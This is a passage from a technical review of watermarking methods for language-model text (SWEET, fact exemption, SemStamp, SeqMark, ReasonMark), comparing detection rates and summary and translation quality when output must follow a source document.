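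Fu and colleagues report no test of detection without the source. In the example scripts, detection is an option in the run that reads the articles and generates the summaries, so the source is available. Their explanation of the lower AUC also suggests that the detector had the source, since human summaries would not turn green unless the detector had used the source to build its lists.

Without the source, a detector would probably miss the watermark in the 60-token example with either way of making the random split. The published algorithm splits only the tokens outside S. A detector without S would split a different set of tokens, get unrelated colours, and give the machine's summary a z-score of about 0. An implementation could instead shuffle the whole vocabulary and add S to the green list afterwards. The 12 unprotected tokens would then keep their colours, but the detector would count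 only about half of the 48 protected ones as green. The total would be about 34 green tokens out of 60, for a z-score of 0.9.

Some people who want to test a text will have the source, such as a teacher who assigned an article for summary or a hospital checking summaries of its own records. A company that runs a summarization service could keep its users' documents, though that is a serious drawback when the documents are confidential. If it did, it could also store the summaries and look up a suspicious text directly. Someone who finds an unattributed summary online may be able to guess which article it came from, but each article they try adds another chance of a false alarm.

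### Short texts are hard to detect under other watermarks too

The semantic-aware watermark makes an existing detection problem worse. Hastuti and colleagues tested the ordinary green-list watermark, at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, on three language models trained for medicine. The models wrote around 200 tokens when continuing medical passages or answering medical questions, and under 100 when condensing patients' questions. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught without flagging any of the unwatermarked texts in the test.

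| Model | Text completion | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | 99.9% | 99.5% | 56.5% |
| BioMistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 32.7% |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 89.0% | 62.0% | 9.1% |

When no false positives are allowed, the detector goes from catching nearly all of Meditron's watermarked summaries to just over half. This standard is strict because a single unusually green human text can raise the threshold for every other text. The AUC for Meditron's summaries is still 0.962, so the detector usually ranks a watermarked summary above an unwatermarked one, even though it can't flag many of them without false positives.

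Predictable text also makes detection harder, whatever its length. Detection is worst for MedLlama on all three tasks, including the longer ones, and its unwatermarked completions have less than half the perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) of the other two models' completions. When fewer words are plausible at each point, there are fewer places where watermarking can change which word is chosen.

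Three other watermarks did little better on the summaries. SWEET, a green-list variant that skips tokens when the model's choice is nearly certain, caught 82.0% of the summaries on Meditron but 1.5% on MedLlama. DiPmark, which is designed to preserve the model's probabilities, caught at most 9% on any of the three models. EXP-edit, which changes how the model samples its tokens, caught 96.0% on BioMistral and almost none on the other two. Including the ordinary green list, only two of the twelve combinations of watermark and model caught more than 60% of the summaries.

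Hastuti and colleagues didn't test the semantic-aware watermark, but their results suggest that summaries contain little evidence of a watermark, and protecting four tokens in five removes most of it.

### Does the gain in quality outweigh the loss?

Fu and colleagues argue that the gains in quality make up for the 12.6% fall in detection, but the 2,167% gain they cite is a best case for the hard watermark. With the soft watermark, the gains are 13% to 26% in ROUGE-2 and BLEU, and only about 2% in ROUGE-1 for BART-large on CNN/DailyMail. Comparing even these smaller gains with the fall in detection has problems.

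Gains in quality and losses in AUC aren't on the same scale. A BLEU score can fall to 0, but a detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, so a small percentage drop in AUC can be a large loss. If the 12.6% drop is relative, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 would fall to 0.83. The chance that it ranks a human text above a watermarked one would more than triple, from 5% to 17%.

The quality gains and detection losses also seem to come from different settings. The main quality results use γ = 0.5, while the plots of z-scores and AUC appear to use γ = 0.05. For BART-base on DART, Fu and colleagues report that at γ = 0.05 a watermark with δ up to 4 has hardly any effect on quality. So in the setting where they measured the detection loss, the ordinary soft watermark may have reduced quality too little for the semantic-aware one to improve it much. At γ = 0.5, where the semantic-aware watermark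 does improve quality, the size of the detection loss is unclear.

A more useful test would compare summary quality at a fixed level of detection performance. Lowering δ under the ordinary watermark also improves summaries. This weakens detection too, but it keeps human text at a z-score of about 0 and needs no source document. The semantic-aware watermark is worth using if it gives better summaries than this at the same AUC and false-alarm rate. Fu and colleagues compare the two watermarks at equal γ and δ, so their results don't show whether it does.

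## What have later methods done for text that must follow a source?

Unlike the semantic-aware watermark, most later methods keep the watermark's pattern fully random and change where they apply it. Some skip tokens where the model has little choice, some exempt facts found in the source, and some mark whole sentences instead of single tokens.

### Skipping predictable tokens

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) introduced SWEET in *Who Wrote this Code?* because the green-list watermark was breaking computer programs, where one wrong token can make the whole program fail. Before each token, SWEET computes the entropy of the model's probabilities,

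$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

and adds δ to the green tokens only if H is above a threshold. After "import numpy as", for example, the next token is almost certainly "np". Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, put the entropy there at 0.048, so SWEET would leave that token alone. The detector recomputes the entropies and runs the usual z-test on the tokens above the threshold. A person's text still scores about 0.

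SWEET works well for code. Without a watermark, StarCoder, a model trained to write programs, solved 33.4% of the Python problems in a standard test. At settings where detection had an AUC of at least 0.9, it solved 25.3% with the green-list watermark and 32.6% with SWEET.

The results for summaries and translations are much weaker. When Le and colleagues tested SWEET on XSum, ROUGE-L fell from 20.5 to 18.5, and only 52% of the texts the detector flagged were watermarked, compared with about 50% for random flagging. On translated paragraphs, SWEET's AUC was 0.61, below the green list's 0.72. In *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage for SWEET on translation, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.82.

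SWEET also leaves many facts unprotected. Ye and colleagues found that, at equal detection rates, it caused slightly more factual errors than the green list on all three models they tested. Many tokens that carry facts had entropy above SWEET's threshold, which was 0.695 in their test. If a model gives the right date a probability of 0.8 and splits the rest evenly among ten other dates, the entropy is about 0.96, so SWEET applies the watermark. If the right date is red and half of the other probability is green, a δ of 2 cuts the right date's probability from 0.8 to 0.49. SWEET also watermarks fewer tokens than the green list, so it probably needs a larger δ on them to reach the same detection rate.

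The detector has to run a language model to compute the entropies, ideally with the original prompt. When Lee and colleagues used generic prompts, detection got worse but was still better than with the green list. Detection declined little when they used a 7-billion-parameter model to check text from a 13-billion-parameter model in the same family. Gu and colleagues replaced the large model with a 130-million-parameter system that predicts only whether entropy is high or low. They got an AUC of 0.941 on the same Python problems, compared with 0.944 for SWEET with the full model. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) changes only the detector, which gives more weight to tokens where entropy is higher.

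The tests with generic prompts and the small predictor were run on code. A missing source would probably matter more for a summary, because a name that is nearly certain given the article is hard to guess without it.

### Exempting facts from the source

Ye and colleagues choose which tokens to protect by their content. Their method uses named-entity recognition software and a set of fixed patterns to find names, dates, numbers and similar details in the context, then removes the watermark's effect on those tokens. This exemption is meant to leave the tokens' probabilities unchanged, whereas the semantic-aware watermark's protected set makes source words more likely than the model would.

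To test this, they gave models a short Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer was in it. Each condition had 1,000 pairs of answers, one watermarked and one not, generated with the same prompt and sampling settings. The questions were split equally between four types of answer: numbers, identifiers such as names and codes, dates and times, and descriptions. The loss of factual accuracy is the share of answers that the watermark turned from right to wrong, minus the share it turned from wrong to right.

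They tested six watermarks on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, adjusting each watermark's strength so that the detector caught the same share of texts for each one. The table gives the losses for Llama, in percentage points, when the detector catches 90% of watermarked texts with a 1% false alarm rate. The last column shows the losses after adding a second fix, which restores the model's attention to the evidence.

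| Watermark | No fix | Facts exempt | Facts exempt, attention restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| SWEET | 15.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GumbelSoft | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| DiPmark | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-Max | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Exempting the facts removes about four-fifths of the green list's errors. Switching to the SynthID-style watermark removes nearly as many, even without exempting the facts. This agrees with the small quality losses that Feng and colleagues found for watermarks that preserve average probabilities. But SynthID can be hard to detect. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (2026) reports an AUC of only about 0.59 for it on 200-token texts.

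It is less clear exactly how the exemption works. Ye and colleagues' formula removes the bonus from fact tokens but keeps it for all other green tokens. In the earlier example at δ = 2, the name's probability would always fall from 0.9 to 0.68. That is worse than the ordinary watermark, which lowers it only when the name is red. But in one experiment, they describe turning the watermark off whenever the next token is factual, which would leave the probability at 0.9. The large drop in errors fits this second version much better.

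The test may also overstate how well the method protects facts. Ye and colleagues chose the test facts with the same kind of entity recognition and pattern matching that the method uses to find facts to protect. A fact that the software tends to miss would go unprotected in practice, but it would also be less likely to appear in the test.

Ye and colleagues don't say that their detector uses the context, and they describe recalibrating the watermark's strength after each fix, which suggests an ordinary detector. An ordinary detector would work, because exempt tokens are green about γ of the time whether a person or the model writes them. They dilute the signal but don't raise the score of human text. For example, if a 60-token summary has 15 fact tokens, γ = 0.5, and 80% of the other tokens are green, its z-score would be 3.5, compared with 4.6 if the watermark covered every token. A detector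 that had the source could leave out the fact tokens and get 4.0.

### Why some errors remain

A watermark can cause a factual error by changing a word that comes before the fact. In an illustration from Ye and colleagues, the watermark changes "the meeting is on" to "the session is on". Both wordings are acceptable, but the model now continues from a different text and may rely less on the source sentence that gives the date.

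They measured this with attention weights, which set how much each earlier token influences the next one. Even when the watermark was turned off for the fact itself, the model gave less weight to the supporting evidence if the preceding text was more strongly watermarked. They also placed the same question first, second or third in a prompt. With a watermark, attention to the evidence was lower when the question came later, but position mattered much less without one. After about 70 tokens, the length of many news summaries, this drift caused more of the green list's errors than the direct effect on fact tokens.

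The second fix increases the attention scores of the facts in the context, by an amount that depends on how strongly watermarked the text is so far and how far the model is into its answer. The fix barely slows generation, but it needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that only buys access to another company's model usually couldn't add it.

Neither fix repairs text that the watermark has already garbled. In one example, the source gave a patient's fasting glucose as 145–162 mg/dL, with a peak of 210 and a low of 78. The watermarked answer gave a range of 145–160, a peak of 200–210 and a low of 73. Applying both fixes restored the correct values. In another answer to the same question, the watermark produced misspelled, broken text. With both fixes, the model gave the right range but left out the peak and the low.

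Strong watermarks still reduce accuracy. When the detector has to catch 98% of texts, the green list lowers Llama's accuracy by 22.3 points, or by 6.3 points with both fixes. At 50% detection, it lowers accuracy by only 2.1 points without either fix.

### Marking whole sentences

A sentence can usually be written in several ways, even when a source fixes most of its words. Le and colleagues argue that watermarks on single tokens leave much of this freedom unused, because once a sentence has begun, its next word may be almost certain, even though a different opening could have led to an equally good sentence.

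Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already built a watermark for whole sentences, *SemStamp*, to survive paraphrasing. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, gives each sentence an embedding that represents its meaning.
2. Three random planes cut the space of possible embeddings into eight regions.
3. The region of the previous sentence seeds a random choice of two regions to accept.
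4. The language model writes candidate sentences until one falls in an accepted region and isn't too close to a plane. After a set number of failures, it keeps the last candidate.

The detector counts how many sentences fall in accepted regions. It needs the encoder and the secret planes but not the language model. The watermark never changes token probabilities, so every candidate is a sentence the model could have written anyway. However, Hou and colleagues needed 13.8 candidates on average for each accepted sentence, and generation took 20.9 times as long. A provider can shorten the wait by generating candidates in parallel.

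SemStamp suits free writing, where one candidate sentence may introduce a new person and another may describe the weather. But good translations of the same sentence mean nearly the same thing, so they tend to fall in the same region. Le and colleagues call this problem "region collapse". If the good translations all fall in a rejected region, the model must either use a worse one or leave the sentence unmarked.

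The probability that a random plane separates two embeddings is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Le and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between good translations of the same sentence, or an angle of about 14 degrees. Three planes would leave two such translations in the same region about 78% of the time. For open-ended text, the similarity was 0.59, and two outputs would share a region about 34% of the time. *k-SemStamp* (2024) groups sentences by meaning instead of dividing the space at random, which helps against paraphrasing but deliberately keeps similar sentences together. In Le and colleagues' tests, its watermark was harder to detect than SemStamp's in both summaries and translations.

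### Spreading similar sentences apart

Le and colleagues' own method, SeqMark, removes what the candidates have in common before applying the planes. The model first writes 50 likely versions of the next sentence, and SeqMark averages their embeddings. It then subtracts this average from each new candidate's embedding and checks which region the result falls in.

Subtracting the average embedding helps by making similar translations easier to separate by direction. Suppose two translations have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point in almost the same direction, about 11 degrees apart. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. For real translations, the subtraction lowered the average similarity from 0.97 to 0.01, so accepted regions will usually contain some good translations.

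The next table compares detection on one-sentence XSum summaries by Llama-2-7B-Chat and on German–English translations from WMT19, a standard collection of news sentences. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are watermarked, recall is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two. The false-alarm rates are calculated from precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of human and watermarked texts. The quality measure is ROUGE-L for summaries and COMET, a score from a trained model, for translations. Without a watermark, the quality scores were 20.5 for summaries and 87.4 for translations.

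| Task | Watermark | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Green list | 85.2 | 30.1 | 44.9 | 5% | 20.1 |
| XSum | SemStamp | 70.6 | 52.8 | 60.4 | 22% | 20.0 |
| XSum | SeqMark | 81.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 23% | 21.6 |
| WMT19 | Green list | 57.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 | 27% | 87.4 |
| WMT19 | SemStamp | 59.5 | 73.7 | 65.9 | 50% | 87.4 |
| WMT19 | SeqMark | 76.9 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 23% | 87.1 |

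SeqMark has the best F1 on both tasks with similar quality, but F1 overstates its lead on XSum. A detector that flagged every text would score 67, well above the green list's 44.9, because high recall raises F1 even when false alarms are common. SeqMark detects every watermarked summary but also flags about 23% of human-written ones, compared with 5% for the green list. The comparison is clearer on WMT19, where SeqMark detects twice as many watermarked translations with slightly fewer false alarms.

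SeqMark's detector gets one yes-or-no result per sentence. If it accepts a quarter of the regions, a human sentence will pass by chance about a quarter of the time. The chance of a false alarm falls below 1% if four sentences all pass, and to about 1 in 65,000 if eight do. A typical news summary of 60 to 80 tokens might have three or four sentences, so SeqMark could be a useful test for summaries, but the result would not be strong enough evidence to accuse a student.

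The evidence from longer texts is more convincing. On 100 translated passages of eight to ten sentences, SeqMark detected every watermarked passage at a 1% false-alarm rate, while SemStamp detected 30% and the green list 11%. Translation quality was similar across the three methods.

Le and colleagues didn't measure factual errors. SeqMark never pushes the model towards a wrong name, but it doesn't check which candidate has the right one. Its factual error rate should therefore stay close to the model's own, though this needs testing.

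### What SeqMark costs

SeqMark generates extra sentences to compute the average and must then find an acceptable candidate. In a translation test, detection stopped improving beyond about 20 sampled sentences for the average, and with 10 to 20, SeqMark ran at about the same speed as SemStamp.

Detection is also demanding, because the detector needs the language model and the prompt, including the source, and must reproduce the sampled sentences exactly to recover the same average. Like the semantic-aware watermark, SeqMark is therefore of little use for an unattributed text whose source is unknown. But having read the source doesn't help a human writer produce sentences that fall in the accepted regions, because which regions are accepted depends on a secret key.

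Le and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the average from the prompt. Detection then no longer requires running the language model, but it still requires the source. On a sample of WMT19 translations, F1 fell from 80.2 to 71.4, still above SemStamp's 65.5.

SeqMark may be easier to remove by paraphrasing than SemStamp. SemStamp resists paraphrasing because similar sentences usually share a region, but SeqMark is designed to separate them. Le and colleagues found that a paraphrasing attack lowered COMET from 85.0 to 80.1, and they argue that an attacker would therefore end up with a worse translation. They don't report how often the watermark was still detected after paraphrasing, and a stronger model could probably reword the text with less damage.

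### Using meaning without needing the source

Liu and colleagues' ReasonMark uses meaning to guide the watermark but doesn't need the prompt at detection. It is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It leaves the reasoning unmarked, picks out the tokens there that seem to matter most, and finds the main direction their embeddings share. In the answer, it splits the vocabulary at random as usual, but gives each green token a bonus of 1.5 plus 3 times its similarity to that direction. A green token with a similarity of 0.5 gets a bonus of 3, and one with a similarity of 0 gets 1.5.

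Meaning affects only the size of the bonus, so tokens are still coloured at random and the ordinary z-test can detect the watermark without the source. But the right name can be red, in which case it gets no bonus.

On German–English translation with Qwen3-32B, Liu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.873 for ReasonMark and 0.824 for the green list. Their quality results are harder to trust. BLEU was only 7.9 without a watermark, whereas Le and colleagues got 39.2 without one on other German–English texts. With ReasonMark, BLEU rose to 9.9. A watermark shouldn't normally improve a translation, so the rise may reflect a problem with the output or the scoring.

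### No direct comparison with the semantic-aware watermark

Neither Ye and colleagues nor Le and colleagues tested the semantic-aware watermark, so their results can't show whether their methods are better. Liu and colleagues' comparison also omits it, as does *SemField* (2026), a recent study of watermarks based on meaning that includes 12 rival methods. Comparing the published scores wouldn't show which methods are better either, because Fu and colleagues measured word overlap at a fixed δ, while Ye and colleagues measured factual errors at a fixed detection rate.
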